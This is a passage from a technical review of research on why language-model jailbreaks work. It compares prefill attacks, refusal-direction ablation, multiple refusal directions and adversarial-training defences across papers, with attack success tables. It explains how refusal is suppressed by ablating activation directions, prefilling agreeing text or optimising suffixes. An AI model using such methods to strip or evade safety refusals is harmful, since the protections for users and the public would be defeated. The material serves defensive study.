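A prefill could work by suppressing the refusals learned in safety training, or the model could just be continuing the text already in its answer. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked the early answer tokens from attending to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left them at about 1%.

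Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the forced words lowered the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the matched control left it at 64%. On the 7B base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, and to 66% with the control. These models depend on the agreeing opening in much the same way as safety-trained ones, so the dependence can't be specific to overriding safety training. Kwon concludes that ordinary continuation of text is the main mechanism.

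Safety training did make some difference. Of the probability that the block took away from complying words, 24% went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't say whether this is a suppressed refusal returning or just the chat model's default output when the agreeing text no longer influences it as strongly.

The base-model result is good evidence that continuation contributes, but weaker evidence that it explains nearly everything. Blocking attention left about three quarters of the chat model's answers without a refusal, and it can't affect the first word the model writes, because the activation at the last forced token determines that word. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support the same reading with a different method and larger models. In the simplified model used earlier for restoration, a prefill would be the attack that only adds a push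 to comply, while ablation removes the refusal component.

Kwon is the paper's only author, and most of the experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Kwon measured refusal rates by matching stock phrases. This seems to have worked for Qwen2.5 1.5B, since Kwon read a sample of 48 unrefused answers and judged 45 of them harmful. It is less reliable for Qwen2.5 7B, where the attack lowered refusals from 98% to 24% but an automatic check found step-by-step harmful content in only 16% of answers. Blocking attention to the forced words in that model reduced harmful content but did not bring back refusal phrases.

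### The refusal component in the answer itself

The mechanism could still be shared if a prefill lowers the refusal component at the answer's tokens instead of the prompt's. A measurement by Kwon seems to support this. At the start of the answer, the projection onto the harm probe's direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it.

Kwon reasonably doesn't accept that interpretation, because forcing the model to open with an offer of a fun fact lowered the projection even further, to −0.82. The projection depends heavily on the words at that position, and refusing and complying answers necessarily contain different words. The direction also comes from a harm probe, so even a fall that wasn't caused by wording would not show that the refusal component had fallen. *HARC*'s finding that refusal signals return late in harmful answers doesn't settle the question either, because its three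 attacks did not include prefill.

Measuring at the same tokens in every case avoids the problem with wording. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) did this by inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The harm signal was weak at the words the model had generated but strong at the inserted tokens, where it became clearer further into harmful answers. A weak signal at generated words therefore doesn't mean the model no longer represents the harm. Researchers could test the reply directly by inserting identical tokens after an agreeing opening and after a neutral one, and measuring activation along the refusal direction there.

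Kwon also ran a causal test. With the weaker opening, the model refused some harmful requests and answered others, and Kwon computed the direction that separates the two groups. Adding this direction under the full attack restored refusal in at most 7% of cases. If a prefill worked by reducing activity along one such direction, adding it back should have restored refusal more often. But Kwon estimated the direction from just 70 requests, and it separated the two groups poorly, so the result is only weak evidence against the reply.

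### Defences that stop one attack and not the other

If prefill and ablation relied on the same weakness, training that protects a model from one should usually help against the other. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on versions of Qwen2.5 7B with different defences. The table gives average harm scores from a classifier, from 0 (no harmful compliance) to 1 (full compliance).

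| Defence | Ablation | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.101 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.002 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.302 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.528 |

Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are perturbed, almost eliminated harm under prefill but left most of the harm under ablation. ART trains a model to keep refusing after an estimated refusal direction is removed. It greatly reduced harm under ablation but tripled it under prefill. ReFAT, Yu and colleagues' method, barely helped against ablation in this comparison and made prefill much more harmful.

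These results are for one model, with each method at its default settings. Latent adversarial training also made more of the model's answers incoherent or evasive, which can lower a harm score without making refusal more robust. Brugere and colleagues' defence reduced harm to 0.052 and 0.022 under the two attacks, but its training includes a separate term for refusing after an agreeing opening.

The weaknesses to prefilling and ablation could still share a cause in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can weaken ablation attacks. Chat models often vary their refusal openings very little. Llama-2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues gave it. Teaching a model to refuse in one fixed way may make the refusal easier to skip with a prefill and to remove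 with ablation, even though the attacks act on different parts of the computation.

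## How many directions carry refusal

Most experiments so far use a single direction for refusal, sometimes with a separate one for harmfulness. If several partly independent directions carry refusal, a jailbreak prompt could weaken one while ablation removes another. The model would comply in both cases, but through different mechanisms.

### Two refusal signals and one threshold

Suppose a simplified model adds two refusal signals, A and B, and refuses if the total is above 6. The table shows the total that remains when an attack removes one or both signals.

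| Normal strengths | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 5, B = 4 | 4, complies | 5, complies | 0, complies |
| A = 8, B = 4 | 4, complies | 8, refuses | 0, complies |
| A = 8, B = 7 | 7, refuses | 8, refuses | 0, complies |

If signal A has a strength of 5 and signal B has a strength of 4, the model needs both to refuse, so removing either one is enough to prevent refusal. Ablation might remove A while a prompt removes B. With strengths of 8 and 4, only an attack on A works. With 8 and 7, either signal alone is enough for a refusal, so an attack has to weaken both.

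A successful ablation of A therefore doesn't show that A is the only refusal signal. The same problem weakens one test of a shared mechanism, which checks whether a jailbreak prompt still increases compliance after ablation. If A and B have strengths of 5 and 4, a prompt that removes B can't increase compliance after A is ablated, because the model already complies. If the strengths are 8 and 7, the ablated model still refuses, and the same prompt would make it comply, which would show that a second signal exists.

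### Searching for directions with gradients

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. Arditi and colleagues had computed their candidates from average activations. Wollschläger and colleagues started with a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to reduce a measure of error. The error was low when a direction had three effects:

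- ablating it made the model answer harmful requests;
- adding it at one layer made the model refuse harmless instructions;
- ablating it left the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.

The resulting directions removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction. On Llama-3 8B, their attack success rate on JailbreakBench was 80.3%, compared with 79.7% for difference-in-means. The loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was also 40% smaller on average.

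The search depended partly on the older method, because the researchers used the difference-in-means direction to generate the harmful answers and refusals that served as training targets. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have limited how much the resulting mechanisms could differ.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues next searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the directions

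r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to b_N are N basis vectors of length one at right angles to each other. With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers excluded negative amounts because these could work against refusal.

Each cone was tested by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. Cones of up to five dimensions were found in all the models tested, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Among the Qwen2.5 models, this decline was slower in the larger ones, perhaps because their longer activation vectors leave room for more distinct directions.

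A cone can exist even if the model has only one refusal signal. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction u, a harmful request produces a signal of 10 along it, and the model refuses if more than 6 remains. Ablating a direction at an angle θ to u removes a share cos²θ of the signal. Ablating either of two perpendicular directions, each at 45° to u, would remove half the signal and leave 5. Ablating any direction between them would remove more, so the model would comply in every case, and a search would find a two-dimensional cone around one signal. With three perpendicular directions equally close to u, ablating any one would remove only a third and leave 6.7, so the model would still refuse when a direction at one of the cone's edges was ablated. This could also explain why higher-dimensional cones contained more weak directions.

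Some evidence suggests that directions in a cone have different effects. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful one for each prompt. This worked better than ablating a single direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly varied answers, but only when the number of attempts was small.

### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

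Removing one of two orthogonal (perpendicular) directions from an activation leaves that activation's projection onto the other unchanged. The removal can still change the projection in later layers, because those layers can use the first direction to compute the second.

For example, let p = (1, 0, 0) and q = (0, 1, 0), and suppose the activation starts as (4, 0, 2). The next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (4, 4, 2). If a researcher ablates p before that layer, the layer receives (0, 0, 2) and adds 0. The projection onto q is then 0 instead of 4, although p and q are orthogonal.

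Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn and measured the other on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later-layer activations.

They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions p and q meet it if, at every layer l under consideration,

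cos(x(l), p) = cos(x(l) after ablating q, p)

cos(x(l), q) = cos(x(l) after ablating p, q)

Ablating either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations, including those in later layers. Meeting this condition doesn't show that the directions affect refusal separately, which needs its own test.

The researchers added a penalty for violating this condition in the first 90% of layers and repeated the search. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each removed refusal more often than a random vector did, but the success rate fell with each additional direction.

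Ablating several of these directions together on Gemma 2 2B tested whether they have separate effects. The attack success rate rose with each added direction, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the single difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce this improvement. This is good evidence that refusal in this model has more than one partly separate component. But it took about four independent directions to match a single difference-in-means direction, so the components don't seem to be equally important. The model may have one strong refusal signal and several weaker ones that matter mainly for requests it only just refuses.

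### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, using 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Six categories concern safety or content policy: general safety, safety concerns from a second dataset, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: requests it cannot carry out, and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover incomplete and unanswerable questions. The last covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses because they sound alarming.

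The table gives some of the similarities between these directions on Gemma 2 9B.

| Pair of refusal directions | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime | 0.917 | 24° |
| General safety and hate speech | 0.695 | 46° |
| Humanizing and unsupported requests | 0.620 | 52° |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.127 | 83° |
| Wrongly refused and incomplete requests | −0.062 | 94° |

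These gaps are unlikely to be sampling noise, because when Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from different prompts in the same category, the average similarity was above 0.95. Subject matter doesn't explain the gaps either, because each category covers many subjects. But each direction comes from comparing requests the model should decline with requests it should answer, so it may partly represent the reason for declining rather than the refusal itself.

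The researchers added each direction to the activations on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, whichever direction they added. The researchers conclude that the choice of direction mainly affects how a model refuses, and that all the directions have much the same effect on whether it refuses.

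The conclusion about style fits Gemma best. Steering it along the humanizing direction made all of the sampled responses to harmful prompts cite the model's limitations. The incomplete-request direction made 76% of responses treat the request as unclear, and the general safety direction made every response cite harm or ethics. But on Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, the most common response under the humanizing direction was an ordinary safety refusal.

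The directions also differ in how readily they cause refusal. At a lower steering strength, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts with the incomplete-request direction and 100% with the hate-speech direction. On Qwen, refusal rates reached only about 50% even with strong steering along the incomplete-request direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that their near-identical results come from high steering strengths, where most directions have reached their maximum effect.

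The categories differed more clearly under ablation. The researchers removed one safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on requests it had originally refused. It no longer refused any of the requests about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still declined 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories about missing information or the model's limits. Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to depend on partly different directions. However, jailbreaks target safety refusals, and removing a single direction was enough to stop most of those.

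### The case for a simpler picture

Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by ablating one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues' own results are similar. On Qwen2.5 14B, ablating the difference-in-means direction alone gave a success rate of 76.2%. Even if other refusal signals exist, the model usually doesn't refuse without the main one.

Several directions could also contribute to a single decision to refuse. One might represent harm, another missing information and a third something the model can't do, with a later step combining them. Strong steering along any of them would then have much the same effect, as Joad and colleagues found. For each category, they also used a sparse autoencoder to list the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered requests. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these features at the same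 layer, though most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably increased the overlap. Kwon looked for a single decision direction under a prefill attack and didn't find one, so the final step may not be one direction either.

Refusal may instead occupy one curved region, or manifold, that no single direction fully covers. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) takes this view. The directions it found were closely aligned with one another, unlike the orthogonal basis of a concept cone. Ablating several could then work better than ablating one because together they cover more of the region.

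A failed ablation can also result from a poor estimate of the direction. Joad and colleagues built two directions from different samples of the same safety dataset. On Gemma, ablating one overturned 1.8% of refusals, and ablating the other overturned 75.8%. On Qwen 7B, they built directions using one method of mixing prompts from all 11 categories, and ablating these overturned between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals, depending on the random sample.

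This sensitivity also complicates the paper's evidence for a shared core of refusal. According to its summary, a direction computed from an even mix of prompts from all categories overturned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals across the three models. In the detailed results, those figures come from other selections of prompts. The evenly mixed directions overturned an average of only 27.0% to 45.8%, depending on the model and the number of prompts.

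In an earlier version of their paper, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B kept refusing after ablation, and they suggested that the model had redundant refusal paths. The revised version used Llama-3 8B and selected the layer by search, and ablation worked much better. Since both the model and the layer changed, the earlier result could reflect real redundancy or a poor choice of layer.

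The same doubt applies to the conclusion in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) that large reasoning models use several dimensions for refusal. In its tests on Qwen3, ablating one direction was enough in smaller models, but the 8B model needed at least three before the attack success rate passed 50%. The conclusion may be true of Qwen3, but size alone can't explain why the 8B model needed more directions, because one was enough for the much larger Qwen 72B in the 2024 study. A better estimate of the first direction might also have reduced the number needed.

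### Which directions jailbreak prompts suppress

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can suppress one of their independent directions. They trained GCG suffixes both to make the model begin its reply by agreeing and to weaken that direction. The suffixes greatly weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. A prompt can therefore weaken a direction other than the usual one, but ordinary jailbreak prompts may not, since these suffixes were trained to do it. Making the model begin by agreeing could also account for some of the successes.

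*HARC* comes closer, since it measured two directions under three existing attacks and found a different pattern for each attack. But those directions represent harmfulness and refusal, which may be successive steps in one process rather than independent refusal signals. They also merged into a single axis at some layers, so the number of directions depends on the layer.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured more refusal directions under ordinary jailbreak prompts, but in a Llama-3 8B model trained to have several. The prompts weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% and did not suppress all the directions in the model.

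None of these studies measured several independent refusal directions in an ordinary chat model under a range of existing jailbreak prompts. Researchers could run suffix, role-play, persuasion and rewriting attacks on a model whose independent refusal directions are already known. They could record how far the activation along each direction falls, compare this with the effect of harmless changes to the text, and then reset the directions one at a time. If a prompt works mainly through the difference-in-means direction, resetting that direction should restore refusal, and resetting the others should have little effect.

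Yu and colleagues' restoration experiments suggest that the difference-in-means direction would often be enough. But for some prompts, their reset adds back more of the refusal signal than the jailbreak removed, and the excess could make up for a drop in a second signal. In the example, raising A from 5 to 7 would likewise bring back refusal after a prompt had removed B. Resetting each direction to its value for the same request without the jailbreak would avoid this problem.

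## Training against ablation and testing on jailbreak prompts

Training offers another test for a shared mechanism. If jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the component that ablation removes, a model that has learned to refuse without that component should also resist jailbreak prompts absent from its training data.

A model could also pass this test because training against ablation includes thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals, and these examples alone might make it more resistant. The fairest comparison is with a control model trained on the same examples without ablation.

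The reverse prediction, that training against jailbreak prompts should also protect a model from ablation, is less certain. Training might teach the model to keep its refusal component high whatever the prompt contains. Jailbreak prompts would then fail, but refusal would still depend on the component, so ablating the component would still stop the model from refusing.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

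Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, usually by searching for an effective attack at every step. Yu and colleagues replaced this expensive search with ablation in ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training. Their data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and 150 harmless requests that sound alarming. The method repeats four steps:

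1. Every four updates, compute a new refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests, because training changes the activations.
2. Take a batch of harmful requests and, with a probability of one half, ablate these directions in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Take a batch of harmless requests and leave their activations alone.
4. Update the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

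The quantity to minimise, averaged over the requests, is

L = −p log P(refusal | x, ablated) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x′)

where x is a harmful request, x′ a harmless one, and p = 0.5. After training, the model runs without any ablation.

The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judge models. The control is plain refusal training on the same data.

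| Model | Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| | Control | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| | ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | Control | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| | ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
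| Gemma 7B | None | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | Control | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| | ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

For GCG and PAIR, the extra data can't explain most of the improvement. On Gemma, the control lowered GCG's success rate by about 7 points, while ReFAT lowered it by about 50. For the human-written templates, the extra data explains most or all of the improvement. On Gemma, the control and ReFAT both lowered the templates' success rate to 9.9%. ReFAT didn't make the models much more cautious in general. After ReFAT training, Llama-3 answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 97.2% before.

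In these results, resistance to suffixes and rewriting rose together with resistance to ablation, as we would expect if the attacks shared a mechanism. However, continuous adversarial training, another method in the same comparison, gave much of the same protection without targeting the refusal direction. It disturbs the vectors that encode the input tokens, choosing each disturbance to make harmful answers more likely. It lowered GCG's success rate to 11.8% on Llama-3 and 14.9% on Gemma, close to ReFAT's results, but ablation still worked 36.5% and 64.4% of the time, respectively. Training a model to refuse under many kinds of disturbance may protect it against suffixes, and ablation would then be just one of the disturbances that help.

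The GCG suffixes that still worked on the ReFAT-trained Llama-3 often produced answers in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that their single refusal direction didn't cover such contexts because they computed it from more ordinary instructions.

Other researchers have had less success with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5 7B and found that it barely helped against ablation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* left it out of its comparisons because ReFAT had no official code and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the published results.

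### Whether ablation is close to the worst case

Yu and colleagues justify replacing the search with ablation by claiming that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation, meaning the change to the activations that does most to make the model comply. Adversarial training aims for

max over θ of [ min over δ of z(h + δ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, z measures how strongly the model prefers a refusal to a compliant answer, and δ is a change of limited size to the activations h.

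To test the claim, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length. They applied each one to the activations for harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and ranked them by the effect on z. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst case. (The printed formula adds the refusal direction, which should make refusal more likely, so its sign is presumably a slip.)

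Comparison with 99 random directions is a weak test of whether a direction is the worst case. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best of the 99 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the true worst-case direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 would probably beat all of them while still being far from the worst case. A gradient search would be a much stronger test. In addition, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers because a direction from there might affect only a refusal's opening words.

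### Ablation at random layers and tokens

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training it removes the direction at random places:

h′ = h − Q M (u · h) u

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token in that layer, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The method removes the direction only where both are 1, which is about a quarter of the token positions across the layers at the researchers' setting of p = 0.5. Unlike ReFAT, it also ablates the direction at tokens in the answer. A fifth of the weight in the training objective goes to examples in which the answer starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and the model must then refuse.

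The researchers tested these two ingredients separately on Llama-3 8B, using the same requests each time. The table gives attack success rates. For the ablation attack, they computed the direction from the trained model itself.

| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Plain refusals | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
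| Refusals under ablation | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Training under ablation alone made the model immune to ablation, but GCG suffixes still worked half the time. Immunity to ablation therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to suffixes, even though suffixes resemble ablation more closely in the model's activations than other jailbreak prompts do. The same training nearly stopped CodeAttack, which resembles ablation less.

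One explanation is that GCG optimizes a prompt to make the model start its answer by agreeing. A model trained only under ablation still continues from such an opening, as its 83.7% prefill rate shows. CodeAttack uses a fixed format, so it can't search for another weakness. The GCG figures come from at most 100 requests, but the difference between 50% and 2% is too large to be noise.

The researchers also varied p while keeping the harmful openings in the training data. The last column is the percentage of harmless test requests that the model refused.

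| p | Ablation, new direction | Ablation, original direction | GCG | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 56.6 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 11.1 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, CodeAttack almost never worked and GCG worked less than half as often as at p = 0. Ablating the original model's direction also lost most of its effect, but ablating a direction newly computed from the trained model still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Refusal seems to have moved to a new direction that ablation could remove but these prompts rarely suppressed. So whether resistance to prompts and resistance to ablation rise together depends on which direction the test ablates.

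General caution explains only some of the gains at high p, where the model refuses nearly half of the harmless test requests. Plain refusal training also made the model refuse 39.5% of harmless requests, yet CodeAttack still worked 58.8% of the time.

In one variant, the researchers recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. GCG's success rate fell to 14.0% and CodeAttack's to 7.5%, but ablation still worked 75.8% of the time. These results agree with ReFAT's original findings on suffix attacks but contradict its findings on ablation.

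The other three models show how much the control matters. On Gemma 7B, training with harmful openings but no ablation lowered GCG's success rate from 46.0% to 2.0%, while ablation still worked 77.4% of the time. On Llama-2 7B, plain refusal training alone cut CodeAttack's success rate from 49.0% to 0.4%. On Mistral 7B, DeepRefusal completely blocked ablation along a previously computed direction, but CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% after plain refusal training.

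### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful change to the activations instead of fixing its direction in advance. Split the model into an early part f, which turns a request x into activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an answer. The method solves

min over θ of [ max over δ of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each example, the method first searches for the change δ, no longer than ε, that makes the desired answer y least likely. It then updates the weights so that the model gives y despite this change. A targeted version instead searches for changes that produce particular harmful answers.

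Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how the untargeted version affects the refusal direction of Llama-2 7B. They compared the original chat model with one trained under changes to layer 4 and another under changes to its input vectors. For each model, they computed a direction at layer 14 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, then ablated it while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. They also ablated directions computed from one model in another. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model still refused.

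| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | Latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Input-trained | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent-trained | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The latent-trained model's direction was the most effective against all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more resistant to directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The claim of greater vulnerability is doubtful because the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. When the latent-trained model's direction is applied to all three models, the latent-trained model refuses most often. Latent training may have made the model slightly more robust and its refusal direction easier to estimate accurately.

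This makes any test that attacks each model with its own direction harder to interpret, because a low success rate may again reflect a poor estimate of the direction.

The researchers also measured the concentration of the differences between harmful and harmless activations. The two strongest components accounted for about 74% of the variance in the latent-trained model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the input-trained model. They had expected latent training to spread refusal over more directions.

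Abbas and colleagues didn't test jailbreak prompts, but three other papers applied both kinds of attack to Llama-3 8B after targeted latent adversarial training.

| Paper | GCG before | GCG after | Ablation before | Ablation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 27.1 | 9.1 | 53.3 | 45.0 |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | 24.0 | 2.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | 17.5 | 4.5 | 92.0 | 51.5 |

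In all three, training reduced GCG's success rate by a much larger proportion than it reduced ablation's, so the reverse prediction fails for this model. The two attacks could still share a mechanism, because training may have made the refusal component harder to suppress with text without making the model less dependent on it.

### Training several refusal directions in turn

If a model can move its refusal to a new direction during training, one response is to remove that direction too and keep training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* does this for ten rounds. Its name comes from safety engineering, where a fail-closed system blocks access when a part breaks. Each round has three steps:

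1. Search the current model for an effective refusal direction, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove this direction and all earlier ones from the activations on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In the second step, removing one direction can bring back a component along another, because the directions aren't always perpendicular. Suppose the first two are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (1, 1, 2). Removing the first gives (0, 1, 2). Removing the second from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which again has a component along the first. The method therefore finds perpendicular vectors that span the same space and removes all of them, leaving (0, 0, 2).

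The researchers tested five models with six prompt attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, human-written templates, persuasion and FlipAttack, which scrambles a request and asks the model to decode it. After training, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, significantly less often than against three of the four competing defences. The difference from latent adversarial training, at 2.1%, was not significant.

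The table compares two of the models. The ablation figure is an average over two directions, the difference-in-means direction and one found by gradient search. The last column is the percentage of alarming-sounding but harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Six prompt attacks | Ablation | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 10.9 | 92.5 | 98 |
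| | Refusals after harmful openings | 2.2 | 9.0 | 26 |
| | Continuous adversarial training | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 2.0 | 37.5 | 60 |
| | DeepRefusal | 1.8 | 26.8 | 70 |
| | Fail-closed | 0.5 | 8.5 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 47.5 | 52.0 | 100 |
| | Refusals after harmful openings | 39.6 | 32.5 | 100 |
| | Continuous adversarial training | 6.6 | 12.5 | 72 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 3.2 | 0.3 | 74 |
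| | DeepRefusal | 7.4 | 7.8 | 62 |
| | Fail-closed | 4.6 | 0.0 | 76 |

On Gemma 2 9B, defences that better resisted jailbreak prompts also tended to better resist ablation. This was not the case on Llama-3, where continuous adversarial training was the best defence against ablation and the worst against prompts, though all the prompt figures are low.

Refusal training without ablation also gave Llama-3 strong protection against both kinds of attack, but the model then refused about three quarters of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. With fail-closed training, it was protected as well or better and answered 92% of those requests. The defences didn't all use the same training set, so the table can't isolate the effect of ablation.

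A better control is a variant that uses the same data and number of rounds but removes only the newest direction each time. On Gemma 2 2B, jailbreak prompts succeeded about five times as often against this variant as against the full method, but still far less often than the 54.8% rate for the same four attacks on the original model. Removing all the earlier directions therefore helps, but much of the protection doesn't depend on it.

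The clearest sign of a shared mechanism is that FlipAttack depends on suppressing the direction that ablation removes, in a Gemma 2 9B model trained on refusals that follow harmful openings. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time after this defensive training, and it lowered the model's refusal component by 96.4%. Restoring the component reduced the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Earlier restoration tests by Yu and colleagues lacked this random control.

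### What prompts do to the new directions

The researchers next measured how much different jailbreak prompts lowered the cosine similarity between the fail-closed Llama-3's activations and each of its first five directions. GCG lowered all five by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%.

On plain harmful requests, the five cosines were 0.07 to 0.08, and on harmless ones they were at most 0.03. A 58% drop from 0.075 leaves about 0.03, so AutoDAN and PAIR can push the first directions nearly to the harmless level. A 35% drop in the others leaves about 0.05, which still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

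The researchers infer that the model keeps refusing because no prompt suppresses every direction at once. That fits the measurements, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When they ablated all ten directions together, harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%, so the model can refuse without any of the ten, presumably because the last round of training trained it to. Directions six to ten were also almost inactive on every type of prompt. The researchers suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear forms of refusal that a search for single directions can't find.

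In the variant that removed only the newest direction during training, ablating all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%. Several of these directions could still cause refusal when the researchers added them to harmless requests. A model can have several directions that cause refusal but no other mechanism that keeps it refusing once they are ablated.

Prefill attacks still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on the fail-closed Llama-3, despite the new directions and the backup. DeepRefusal without harmful openings had nearly the same weakness on the same model. But on the two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, fail-closed training kept prefill success at or below 5.5%.

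### Varying the opening words of refusals

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* asks why refusal is concentrated in so few directions to begin with. It traces the problem to training data in which most refusals start with the same word. For each training example, the gradient at the model's last layer is

g = −w(r) + Σ P(k) w(k)

where r is the first word of the refusal, w(k) is the output vector for word k, and P(k) is the probability the model gives that word. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards w(r). If every refusal starts with the same word, every example pulls the activations in much the same direction.

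The paper measures concentration by stable rank, which divides the total squared size of a set of vectors by the part along their strongest direction. A value of 1 means that everything lies along one line. For the opening words themselves, the formula reduces to

stable rank = number of examples / count of the most common opening

A set of eighty refusals has a stable rank of 1 if they all start with the same word, at most 2 if half of them share a first word, and 16 if 16 openings are used five times each. The resulting activations have a much lower stable rank, around 1 to 3 in the paper's measurements, because the openings are only one influence on them.

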